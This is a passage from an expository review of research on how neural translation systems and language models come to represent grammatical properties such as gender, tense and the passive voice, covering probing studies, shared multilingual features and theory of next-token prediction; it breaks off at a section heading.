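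The same study probed for the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb. At the fourth layer, translation encoders reached about 88% and the autoencoder about 80%. Untrained networks with random weights improved at the first layer and then declined sharply. The gains at higher layers must come from training, since extra layers of computation alone do not make grammatical relations readable.

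Those gains were greatest for relations between distant words. In the lower layers, accuracy fell by as much as 25% as the distance grew, but in the higher layers it fell by less than 5%. Accuracy on semantic tags for events and tense also improved with depth, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that tense is clearer in the upper layer. Full morphological tags, which describe the form of a word, were easiest to read from the first layer. The two results are compatible if the first layer records a verb's ending and later layers compute its role in the sentence.

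### Changing the target language

If translation makes a property readable because the decoder needs it, changing the target language should change which properties are readable. Bisazza and Tump tested this with three systems that translated French into Italian, German and English respectively, each a three-layer LSTM with attention. They used European Parliament proceedings that had been translated into all three target languages, so every system read the same French sentences.

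The researchers probed for the tense of verbs and for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives. Number usually stays the same in translation. For example, the translations of "Les arbres sont hauts" ("the trees are high") have a plural noun in all three target languages. Gender is less predictable. "La pomme" ("the apple") is feminine, like the Italian "la mela", but the German "der Apfel" is masculine and the English noun has no grammatical gender.

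Probes could recover tense and number from the encoder's states whatever the target language was, but their accuracy on gender depended heavily on that language. It was highest for the system that translated into Italian, lower for German and lowest for English. Translation quality doesn't explain this order, because the English system had the highest BLEU score, 39.4, against 32.6 for Italian and 25.4 for German.

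Bisazza and Tump tested whether the system that translated French into Italian had recorded French gender simply because the two languages are closely related. They replaced every gender-marked word on the Italian side with its masculine form and trained the system again. The target's vocabulary and word order were still Italian, but the decoder no longer had to predict whether a word was masculine or feminine. The gender probe's accuracy fell sharply, although the BLEU score rose slightly to 33.2, perhaps because the target vocabulary was smaller. The original system had therefore recorded French gender mainly because it helped to predict Italian gender.

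Bisazza and Tump call such an encoder "lazy" because it records a grammatical feature mainly when it can transfer that feature to the target words. Their evidence is strong for gender but weaker for tense, because all three target languages mark tense. French also distinguishes the imperfect ("il mangeait") from the simple past ("il mangea"), and English can translate both as "he ate". A lazy encoder might fail to distinguish these two forms when the target language is English, but a single accuracy score for four tenses could obscure this if one of the forms were rare.

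They also trained one system on all three targets, with a marker at the start of each French sentence to select the target language. The average accuracy of the gender probe rose from 0.68 for the separate systems to 0.77, and the differences between target languages shrank. Tense and number did not change significantly, and the average BLEU score fell by 0.9%. Perhaps the shared encoder had to record gender for Italian and kept doing so when the target was English.

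Belinkov and colleagues (2019) also found that training an encoder to translate into several languages helped, though they tested a different property. They probed English encoders for semantic relations, such as who performs an action. An encoder trained only to translate into Czech scored 78.8%, and one trained with four target languages scored 81.2%. Doubling the size of the Czech-only network's states raised its score to just 79.3%, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain.

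*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that the target language had a large effect on gender information, this time in transformers. English–German encoders held more gender information than those for any other pair, by a margin of 30%, although translation results were similar across pairs. However, a multilingual system with language-specific components held more gender information than a fully shared one. Adding target languages can therefore help an encoder record gender, but sharing the whole network is not always the best way to do it.

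### Studies that found little effect

Other experiments suggest that the target language hardly matters. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained systems to translate the same Arabic talks into English, German or Hebrew. Probes for parts of speech and morphological tags did best on the encoder trained to translate into English, followed by German and then Hebrew, even though Hebrew is related to Arabic and shares much of its rich system of word forms.

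The differences were small, and the revised version of the study gives a similar result for two other source languages. These are accuracies on parts of speech:

| Source language | Target: English | Target: Arabic | Target: the source itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Czech | 75.7% | 75.2% | 71.8% |

Translating into a different foreign language lowered scores by less than a point, while copying the sentence instead of translating it lowered them by about four. Belinkov and colleagues (2019) reported that the choice of target language made a difference of 2–3% for parts of speech and morphology, and about half a point for semantic tags.

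Grammar may have been easiest to read from the Arabic–English encoder because that system was better at translating. Its BLEU score was 24.7, compared with 9.9 for Arabic–Hebrew. This explanation is limited to systems that actually translate, because the autoencoder had the highest BLEU score of all and the least readable grammar.

In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) looked at larger structures. They trained systems on about 11 million English sentences from United Nations documents, with Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish or English itself as the target language. For each word, they trained a probe to predict the type of phrase directly above it in the parse tree, and the types of the next two phrases above that. For example, a word may belong to a noun phrase inside a verb phrase inside a clause. The baseline was the most common answer for each word.

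The encoders for all five foreign languages beat this baseline on phrases, and their accuracies differed by less than 2%. They also did well or badly on the same kinds of phrase, with a correlation above 0.98 between the scores of any two encoders across phrase types. The English autoencoder was again the exception and did not consistently beat the baseline. On parts of speech, however, every encoder fell slightly below the baseline, so these deep states were a poor source of information about a property that the word itself largely determines.

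Chang and Rafferty then compared the 50 sentences on which the probes did best with the 50 on which they did worst. Sixteen of the worst sentences, and none of the best, left out a form of "be" or placed one noun phrase directly after another to describe the same thing, as in "Grant, the star baker". Infinitives with "to" and negations with "not" were much more common among the best. The encoders seem to depend on words that make the structure explicit, but the worst sentences were also more than twice as long as the best, which may explain some of the difficulty.

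This matters for voice because English usually marks the passive with a form of "be", which is missing from one of Chang and Rafferty's examples, "He pronounced the homework finished". Shi and colleagues' 95% result may therefore apply more to ordinary passives with "was" or "were" than to participles that stand alone, though neither study measured this.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

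Both studies could be correct, because the target language could matter greatly for gender and very little for phrase structure, which Chang and Rafferty probed. A translator has to work out which words form the subject and where a subordinate clause begins, whatever the target language, but can usually ignore the mostly arbitrary gender of a French noun when translating into English.

This doesn't fully reconcile Bisazza and Tump with Belinkov and colleagues, who also studied gender, number and tense but combined all these features in one tag. A German verb might have the tag "third person, singular, present, indicative", and their Arabic data had 1,969 different tags. A change in one feature can disappear in the total if another changes in the opposite direction. Bisazza and Tump make this criticism and add that the differences between target languages in Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 study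 were very small and possibly not significant.

The design of the probes may also matter. Bisazza and Tump tested their probes only on words that were not in the probes' training data. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised each noun's gender would appear to detect gender in every encoder, whatever the target language, making any real difference between encoders look smaller.

Translation quality, the remaining candidate, does not explain the results in general, though it could explain the poor result for Hebrew, since a weak system may learn little about its source. In Bisazza and Tump's experiment, the system that translated best recorded gender worst. Chang and Rafferty's encoders recorded nearly the same structure, although their BLEU scores ranged from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, which is another reason not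 to rely on them much. In 2019, Belinkov and colleagues acknowledged the conflict with Bisazza and Tump's results and called for a more thorough study.

The difference between gender and the other properties is the most convincing of these explanations, because Bisazza and Tump changed gender marking directly and left almost everything else alone. A similar experiment for tense could use Chinese, whose verbs do not change form for tense. If encoders generally keep only the grammar that the target language marks, tense should be harder to read from an encoder that translates English into Chinese than from one that translates English into French. Chang and Rafferty had both kinds of system, but they did not probe for tense separately.

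The older results may not carry over to transformers. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, compared transformers with recurrent networks on English and German without using a probe. For each word in a sentence, they found the ten words elsewhere with the most similar hidden states. In the English–German transformer, 67% of these neighbours were related to the word in a dictionary database, for example as synonyms or opposites, compared with 24% in the recurrent network. When they compared the grammatical structures around the neighbours, the transformer was not necessarily better. A translation system can improve more through its representation of word meaning than through its representation of grammar.

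### Translation by large language models

Large language models translate without a separate encoder, and they learn mostly from ordinary documents instead of matched sentence pairs. They now handle many grammatical difficulties well. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, tested leading models by having them translate short items into another language and back, using seven languages that included Czech and Kinyarwanda. The models scored near the maximum on negated or hypothetical conditions, degrees of possibility and chains of pronouns. They struggled most consistently with passages about two people of the same gender, where only the situation shows whom a pronoun means. Their translations of these passages tended to preserve what happened but not who did it.

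Such scores do not show how the models represent grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of Llama 3 and Aya 23, in versions with 8 billion weights each. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Aya 23's developers designed it for 23 languages. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. They then looked for the features that most affected probes for tense, number, gender and other properties in each language.

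Up to half of the most influential features for a property were the same across languages. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. Llama developed a shared representation of grammar despite being trained mostly on English, and the degree of sharing was similar in Aya.

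The researchers also changed a single feature while the models translated among English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely disturbed the other properties they tested. However, they measured success with the same probes. They also often had to push a feature far beyond its natural values, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translation. The translation tests covered tense, number and gender, but not voice.

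*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for number. It identified a feature that makes plural verbs more likely in a language model's output. The words this feature promotes most include the French "sont" ("they are"), the Italian "hanno" ("they have") and the Portuguese "são" ("they are").

If a model records grammar in a form that many languages share, its reading of a French sentence should depend less on whether it is about to write Italian or English. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that language models translate in this way, through a common set of features that they also use for other tasks. They first tried to predict the BLEU score for each source language $S$ and target language $T$ from separate scores for the two languages:

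$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ measures how well the model translates from the source language and $\beta_T$ how well it translates into the target language. The formula has no term specific to a pair such as French and Italian, yet it accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1 and 88% in Aya 23. This fits their hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about grammar. Bisazza and Tump's French–English system had a high BLEU score even though it captured gender poorly, so an overall score can easily hide what a model ignores in a particular pair.

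Brinton and colleagues then studied the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. They tested 56 combinations of source and target language and found that some heads were among the 20 most influential in every one. Disabling the ten heads that most favoured correct translations lowered BLEU scores about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at answering multiple-choice questions in a single language, but had a smaller effect on their judgments of whether sentences were grammatical. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied 20 translation directions and found that one small set of heads selects the target language and a different set preserves the meaning of the sentence.

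In the most direct comparison with the older translation systems, Brinton and colleagues took models that had finished their general training and trained them further on Xhosa, a language that was rare in their earlier training data. They trained one version on English–Xhosa sentence pairs and the other on text without translations, 80% of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German.

| Xhosa-to-English translation | Before | After unmatched text | After sentence pairs |
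|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 16.8 BLEU | 24.8 BLEU | 24.9 BLEU |
| TinyAya (3 billion weights) | 23.5 BLEU | 26.6 BLEU | 27.8 BLEU |

Training on unmatched text improved Llama 99% as much as training on sentence pairs did, and TinyAya 73% as much. Both versions learned by next-token prediction, so predicting ordinary Xhosa text taught the models much of what they needed to translate it. But the models already had features that many languages share, and Brinton and colleagues leave open whether a model can develop these without some translated text in its original training data.

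## Why does predicting the next word make a model represent grammar?

A translation encoder can learn tense because the target text depends on it, but a language model trained only on English text has no translation to predict and can learn tense only from the words that come next. The loss function determines how much the model benefits from learning it.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that word $y$ follows context $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's estimate. The average loss, in bits per word, has two parts:

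$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y \mid x)\big] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The expected loss in next-word prediction is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the model's divergence from the true probabilities, which is zero only if the model gets them all right. Training can lower only the divergence. If a property changes which words can follow, a model that ignores it has a higher divergence than one that tracks it.

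A toy language has four verb forms, "walked", "ran", "walks" and "runs", and four equally common contexts. "Yesterday she" and "Last week he" are always followed by a past form, and "Every day she" and "Usually he" by a present form. Within each tense, both verbs are equally likely. A model that ignores tense can do no better than give each verb a probability of 1/4, for an average loss of 2 bits per verb. A model that tracks tense gives 1/2 to each of the two possible verbs, which lowers the loss to 1 bit. This is the lowest possible average loss, because the entropy of the verb given its context is 1 bit. Partial knowledge of tense also helps, since a model that puts 90% of its probability on the right tense, split evenly between the two verbs, has a loss of about 1.15 bits.

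To reduce its loss in this way, the model needs hidden states that differ with tense. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if a model gives several contexts the same hidden state, no later calculation can recover the differences between them. The best the model can then do is predict the average of the true distributions for those contexts, and its extra loss is their average divergence from that mixture. In the example, merging all four contexts adds exactly 1 bit of loss. Merging "Yesterday she" with "Last week he" adds no loss, because the same words can follow both.

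The output layer also explains why a linear probe can find the difference. A language model has an output vector $w_y$ for each word, and it scores the word by multiplying this vector with the final hidden state $h$. After the softmax, the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their vectors:

$$\log \frac{q(\text{walked} \mid x)}{q(\text{walks} \mid x)} = (w_{\text{walked}} - w_{\text{walks}}) \cdot h$$

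If the model tracks tense, the dot product of the last hidden state with the vector $w_{\text{walked}} - w_{\text{walks}}$ is positive after "Yesterday she" and negative after "Every day she". Training has therefore built a linear probe for tense into the model. This argument applies only to the last hidden state and to places where a verb can come next. Earlier layers could store tense in some other form.

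### A matrix of possible next words

At the start of training, the model gives each of the four words a probability of about 1/4. The first training step moves the hidden state for a context in this direction:

$$\sum_y \big[p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x)\big]\, w_y$$

For "Yesterday she", the number in brackets is +1/4 for "walked" and "ran" and −1/4 for "walks" and "runs". The numbers for "Last week he" are the same, so the two contexts move in the same direction even though they share no words. The two present-tense contexts move in the opposite direction.

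Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study this effect for a whole set of training data. Their *support matrix* has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. They then centre the matrix by subtracting each column's average. In the example, every context allows two of the four words, so the average is 0.5 and the centred entries are +0.5 and −0.5:

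| | Yesterday she | Last week he | Every day she | Usually he |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ran | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| walks | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| runs | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A *singular value decomposition* breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs a direction for the words with a direction for the contexts, and its singular value measures its strength. This matrix, $\tilde{S}$, needs only one pattern:

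$$\tilde{S} = 2\,u v^{\top}, \qquad u = v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\, 1,\, -1,\, -1)^{\top}$$

The vector $u$ separates past forms from present forms, and $v$ separates the contexts that require them. Tense is the only direction in the matrix, with a singular value of 2. There is no direction for the difference between walking and running, or between "she" and "he", because these differences don't affect which words are possible.

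The context "She" allows all four words, so its column contains four 1s. The column's average is 1, and all its centred entries are 0. Adding it therefore leaves the singular value at 2 and provides no information about tense. This would be true even if a past form followed "She" 70% of the time, because the matrix records only whether a word can follow a context, not how often. A model could still use that preference to lower its loss after "She" from 2 bits to about 1.88.

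### What the vectors converge to

In an earlier analysis, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024), long training splits the model's scores into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the odds among the possible words, such as the 70% preference after "She". The other grows without limit, because a word's probability reaches zero only if its score falls infinitely far below the others. The centred support matrix approximates the direction of this growing part, which depends only on which words are possible.

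The word vectors $W$ and the context vectors $C$ come to factor this matrix, up to an overall scale:

$$W \propto U\,\Sigma^{1/2} R, \qquad C \propto R^{\top} \Sigma^{1/2} V^{\top}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the word and context directions, $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and $R$ is an arbitrary rotation. In the example, "walked" and "ran" have a coordinate of about +0.71 along the tense direction, as do the two past contexts. The present forms and contexts have −0.71, and "She" has 0. Multiplying a word's coordinate by a context's gives the +0.5 or −0.5 in the table. The model's vectors reproduce the table even though the model never builds it.

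This result also implies that two contexts have vectors that point in the same direction if the same set of words can follow them, even if the words' frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a four-layer transformer on simple stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. When its loss had almost reached the entropy limit, the similarities between its context vectors closely matched the predicted pattern.

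### Stronger directions come first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis add an account of the order in which a model learns. They replace the usual loss with a squared error, for which an exact solution exists. If the vectors start out very small, with a size of $e^{-\delta}$, the strength of direction $k$ at time $t$ is

$$s_k(t) = \frac{\sigma_k}{1 + (\sigma_k e^{2\delta} - 1)\,e^{-2\sigma_k t}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is its singular value. The strength stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly to $\sigma_k$ at a time of about $\delta / \sigma_k$. A direction with twice the singular value therefore takes about half as long.

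We can see this in the example by adding four nouns and four contexts, such as "She saw the", that allow any of the nouns but none of the verbs. The matrix now has a second direction, which separates nouns from verbs and has a singular value of about 3.16. The tense direction still has a singular value of 2. With $\delta = 8$, the noun–verb direction reaches half its final strength at time 2.7, and the tense direction at time 4.2, so the model learns that the next word must be a verb before it learns which tense the verb must have.

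Networks trained with the usual loss also learn broad distinctions before finer ones, although the proof does not cover this case. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is", with an animal or plant as the next word. The model separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and developed finer distinctions, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200.

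They also built the matrix for 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from the same kind of simple stories. Most of its individual directions had no clear meaning, so they grouped the words by their signs on several directions. Words that were positive on the two strongest directions were verbs. The third direction split these into past and present forms, and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from other present forms. In real text, tense therefore required combining three directions, and a distinction related to aspect required more. The researchers identified the groups by looking at their most typical words and did not measure how accurately the signs predicted tense.

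### What the theory leaves out

The proofs treat every context vector as freely adjustable, as though a model could store a separate vector for each context in its training text. A real network has to compute the vector from the words. The theory therefore can't explain how a model handles "Last Tuesday she" if that phrase never occurred in training. The network must reuse what it has learned about "last" and "Tuesday", and how it does so depends on its architecture.

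They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such a model keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest, and a small experiment with three dimensions supports this. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) finds that a simplified model, which uses only the current token, can still learn to predict well from a random start when its vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

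The third assumption is that training continues indefinitely. The theory models this by adding a penalty on large vectors and shrinking the penalty to zero. In practice, developers stop training long before it approaches this limit. Even in the limit, the centred support matrix is provably the right one only in symmetric cases like the example. In other cases, the evidence for it comes from experiments.

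A direction's importance for prediction can also differ from the size of its singular value. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the matrix of output vectors in language models and finds that its weakest directions affect predictions more than their size suggests. One possible reason is that the strong directions rule out implausible words, while the weak ones help the model choose among the plausible words that remain. The weak directions would then help it choose between "walked" and "ran" after "Yesterday she".

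### Contexts that occur only once

The support matrix can reveal tense only if different contexts share possible next words, but most long contexts occur once, with one next word. Suppose the training text contains "Yesterday she walked", "Last week he ran", "Every day she walks" and "Usually he runs", once each. Each column of the matrix then has a single 1. After centring, the matrix has three directions with equal singular values, and the two past contexts are no more alike than a past and a present one, so the matrix no longer reveals tense.

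Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested whether networks can find categories that the labels don't reveal. In the simplest of their three artificial languages, each context contained a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels connected "red circle" with "red square", yet small transformers put contexts of the same colour or shape close together early in training. In some of the models, the similarities between contexts matched these categories almost perfectly. The grouping then faded over 10,000 passes, as the networks moved towards spacing all eight labels equally far apart.

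The same thing happened in a language where the answer depended on a word's position in a tree, but the narrower networks kept more of the grouping there. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model, that the first training step favours the hidden categories if several contexts share each answer. Similar inputs start out with similar vectors, so a change that helps one context also affects the others.

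It is unclear how far this applies to real language models. They are typically trained on most of their text only once, so they may never reach the late stage in which the grouping fades. Their shortest contexts do repeat, followed by many different next words, and could provide the shared evidence that long contexts lack. Zhao and colleagues leave both questions open.

### Tense as a hidden cause of the text

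Other theories assume that concepts such as tense exist and help to generate the text. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe each word as a combination of yes-or-no concepts. "Walked" combines past with walking, and "runs" combines present with running. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "Yesterday she" fixes the tense but not the verb. The researchers then ask when a concept has the same direction for every word. For tense, this means that $w_{\text{walked}} - w_{\text{walks}}$ is parallel to $w_{\text{ran}} - w_{\text{runs}}$.

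They give two reasons why it might. The first uses contexts that leave the tense open. If 70% of the verbs after "She" are past, whichever verb it is, a well-trained model must satisfy

$$(w_{\text{walked}} - w_{\text{walks}}) \cdot h_{\text{She}} = \log\frac{0.35}{0.15} = (w_{\text{ran}} - w_{\text{runs}}) \cdot h_{\text{She}}$$

If the odds of past to present tense are the same in all such contexts, the two differences can disagree only in directions that these contexts do not use. In this account, "She" provides evidence about how the model represents tense, even though its column in the support matrix is zero. But the condition is strict, since some verbs are more common in the past tense than others, and Jiang and colleagues consider it too strong for real language.

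The other reason is that some contexts settle the tense. Training pushes the probability of "walks" towards zero after "Yesterday she", and the probability of "walked" towards zero after "Every day she". If the context vectors are fixed, this is a two-class classification problem, and gradient descent gradually turns $w_{\text{walked}} - w_{\text{walks}}$ towards the direction that separates the two classes of context by the widest margin. The same contexts separate "ran" from "runs", so $w_{\text{ran}} - w_{\text{runs}}$ turns towards the same direction. Jiang and colleagues proved this for one part of the training problem, and extended the proof to context vectors that change during training.

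In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00 for the output vectors. The researchers also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages from a dataset of translated books. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two sentences' hidden states in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with differences between the model's output vectors. These differences were more similar for matching concepts than for unrelated ones, but much less similar than in the simulations. The simulations had built-in yes-or-no concepts, whereas a concept in real language may need more than one dimension.

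Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that each word reveals all its concepts. English needs this freedom, because "put" can be either past or present. They derive an approximate formula for the last hidden state:

$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

Each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concepts, such as past and walking, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for every context. Suppose a context makes the past 90% likely, with both verbs equally likely. The log probabilities are then about −0.8 for each past combination and −3.0 for each present one. If a context makes the present 90% likely instead, these values swap. Since $h$ is a linear function of these values, a linear probe can recover the tense as long as $A$ preserves the difference.

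The formula depends on the output vectors varying in enough independent directions, and on the context and next word together almost revealing the concepts. The proof also relies on a set of words for which the probabilities of the concepts differ only slightly. "Walked" and "walks" do not meet this condition, because replacing one with the other changes the probability of past tense from 1 to 0, so the proof would have to use other words.

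Liu and colleagues tested the theory on models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, using 27 sets of word pairs in which the two words differ in one concept. They compared the direction between the words in each pair with the weights of a linear classifier for the concept. Each direction mostly matched the classifier for its own concept and not the others. Some agreement was likely anyway, because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs.

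The support matrix shows how a category such as tense can emerge from text. Jiang and Liu instead assume the category and explain why its representation should be linear. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), existing work explains particular links between token prediction and useful representations but still lacks a common framework.

### Do good models have the same hidden states?

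*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes the claim that a model recovers the true causes of a text from the claim that it learns representations that match those of other models trained on that text. The second claim is easier to prove. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that a large family of models is *identifiable* up to a linear map. This means that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities in every context, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, an invertible linear map converts the last hidden states of one into those of the other. A linear probe for tense that works on one model can then be converted to work on the other.

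*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this to models with different numbers of dimensions. Under suitable conditions, either all or none of the models that produce the same probabilities have a given linear property. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) derives an approximate version for earlier layers.

Real models never agree exactly, however, and nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models that are both nearly certain of the same next word in every context but arrange the contexts differently. Lengthening the output vectors shrinks the divergence between the two models' predictions towards zero but leaves their hidden states unchanged, and no linear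 map converts one arrangement into the other. Such a model could separate "walked" from "walks" along one direction and "ran" from "runs" along an unrelated one, with no general direction for tense.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that a small divergence between two models' predictions does guarantee similar hidden states if no word's probability falls below some minimum. But the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 50,000 words, the minimum can be at most 1/50,000, and the bound on the squared difference between the models' scores is then at least 23 million times the divergence. They also trained small image classifiers to imitate the predictions of larger ones. The small models matched the predictions well but lost concepts that a linear probe could read in the originals. Small models trained to match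 the scores instead preserved these concepts much better.

Hong describes other ways in which good prediction does not determine a model's internal state. Stretching the hidden states tenfold along the tense direction and shrinking the output vectors along it by the same factor changes no predictions. The distance between past and present states therefore doesn't by itself measure how important tense is to the model. The output layer can also ignore some directions in a hidden state, so information there can change from word to word, or be wrong, without affecting the loss for the next word.

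A model may also drop anything that does not affect the next word. Suppose "she" and "he" are each as likely after "Yesterday" as after "Usually". The model can then predict the next word as well as possible without representing tense, although it will need tense one word later to predict the verb. A recurrent network has to carry the tense forward because it has no other access to earlier words, and the loss at the verb trains it to do so. A transformer can attend to "Yesterday" when it reaches the verb, so a probe's failure to find tense in its last hidden state for "Yesterday" would not show that the model does not use tense.

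Language models keep more information than they need to predict the next word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compares prompts that have the same correct answer and differ only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon. The hidden states remained distinct in all three models tested, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families.

### More than one direction, and rare properties

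A model can lower its loss by tracking tense, but it doesn't have to represent tense as a single direction. The theories that predict one direction per concept mostly use concepts with two values. Many languages have more than two tenses, and some properties don't naturally fit on a line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They trace this to the text, where how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction could represent the month.

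The argument also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn rare properties. If a distinction saves 1 bit but matters only once in a million words, learning it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit per word. Contrasts that appear in few contexts are also weaker in the support matrix. In the four-word example, a contrast with $n$ contexts on each side has a singular value of $\sqrt{2n}$. This is 2 with two contexts on each side and 20 with 200, so a model learns the second contrast about ten times faster. If training stops early or the model runs out of dimensions, it may never learn the weaker one.

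Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this delay in a small image classifier trained on two common classes with 100 images each and two rare classes with 10 each. By step 13 it distinguished the common classes but still misclassified the rare ones, and it didn't classify all four correctly until about step 60. They then used a simplified model of such unbalanced data and gave each example of a common class less weight. All the distinctions emerged at the same time, which confirms that the imbalance caused the delay.

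## What in the training text teaches a model when the passive is allowed?

Predicting text rewards a model for tracking voice, but the text doesn't label which sentences are impossible. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting." This can't be explained just by their never having heard "last" in the passive, because most have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept it. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) asked what a learner could use to tell verbs like "last" from verbs like "defenestrate."

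Linguists sometimes call this problem Baker's paradox. Innate rules alone are unlikely to solve it, because the exceptions differ between languages. English doesn't allow "A new car is had by John", but Kinyarwanda has a normal passive that means "Two buttons are had by the shirt". Learners must get some of the answer from the language around them.

### Two kinds of indirect evidence

A model has direct evidence that a verb can be passive when the training text uses that verb in the passive. Indirect evidence comes from other sentences, and Leong and Linzen tested two hypotheses about it.

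Under the *entrenchment* hypothesis, a learner tracks how often a verb appears in the active and in the passive. Suppose an ordinary verb is passive in a quarter of its transitive uses. The chance of seeing $n$ such uses without a passive is then $(3/4)^n$, which is 24% for five uses and about 0.3% for twenty. Five active uses of "defenestrate" are therefore only weak evidence that it can't be passive. "Last" is much more common, so the absence of its passive is strong evidence that the passive isn't allowed.

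Under the *affectedness* hypothesis, a verb allows the passive if it describes an event that changes its object's state, location or existence. Defenestrating an editor changes the editor's location, so "defenestrate" should allow the passive, while "last" should not, because a meeting doesn't change the hour it lasts.

Either hypothesis could explain both examples. The hypotheses are hard to separate in ordinary text because verbs that leave their objects unaffected also tend to be rare in the passive.

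### Comparing models with speakers

Leong and Linzen first measured how bad each passive sounds. They wrote 140 pairs of active and passive sentences with 28 verbs. Ten of the verbs were ordinary, such as "drop" and "see", and linguists had described the other 18, such as "last", "cost" and "resemble", as resisting the passive. They had 84 English speakers rate sentences from 0 to 100, and excluded 24 who had misjudged too many unrelated sentences.

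The *passive drop* is the active sentence's rating minus the passive one's. It averaged 61.9 points for verbs of duration ("last", "take", "require") and 8.9 for ordinary action verbs. It was only 8.4 for "emit", "radiate" and similar verbs, although linguists had listed them as exceptions. Speakers' judgments form a scale, and a model that only sorted verbs into two groups would miss much of this variation.

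The researchers then trained five small transformers with the design of GPT-2 on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as a person meets by adolescence. They computed each model's passive drop from the probabilities it gave to the whole sentences:

$$\text{passive drop} = \log p(\text{active}) - \log p(\text{passive})$$

The two sentences share almost all their words, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of rare vocabulary.

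The drop in the models' scores from active to passive correlated with the drop in human ratings at 0.91 when averaged by verb and at 0.65 for individual sentence pairs. The consistency of the human ratings limits the sentence-pair correlation to an estimated 0.93. A model that predicts each word from the previous two reached 0.68 by verb and 0.34 by sentence pair. Some of the evidence for when the passive is allowed is therefore in short sequences such as "was lasted by", but the transformers had learned more than that.

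The agreement was much weaker on 475 verbs from an earlier study by Ambridge and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.42 by verb. The human ratings in that study were less consistent, which explains only part of the difference. The ordinary verbs among Leong and Linzen's 28 were also common and must often have appeared in the passive, so a high correlation on these verbs doesn't show that the models would accept a passive as rare as "was defenestrated".

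### Removing a verb's passives

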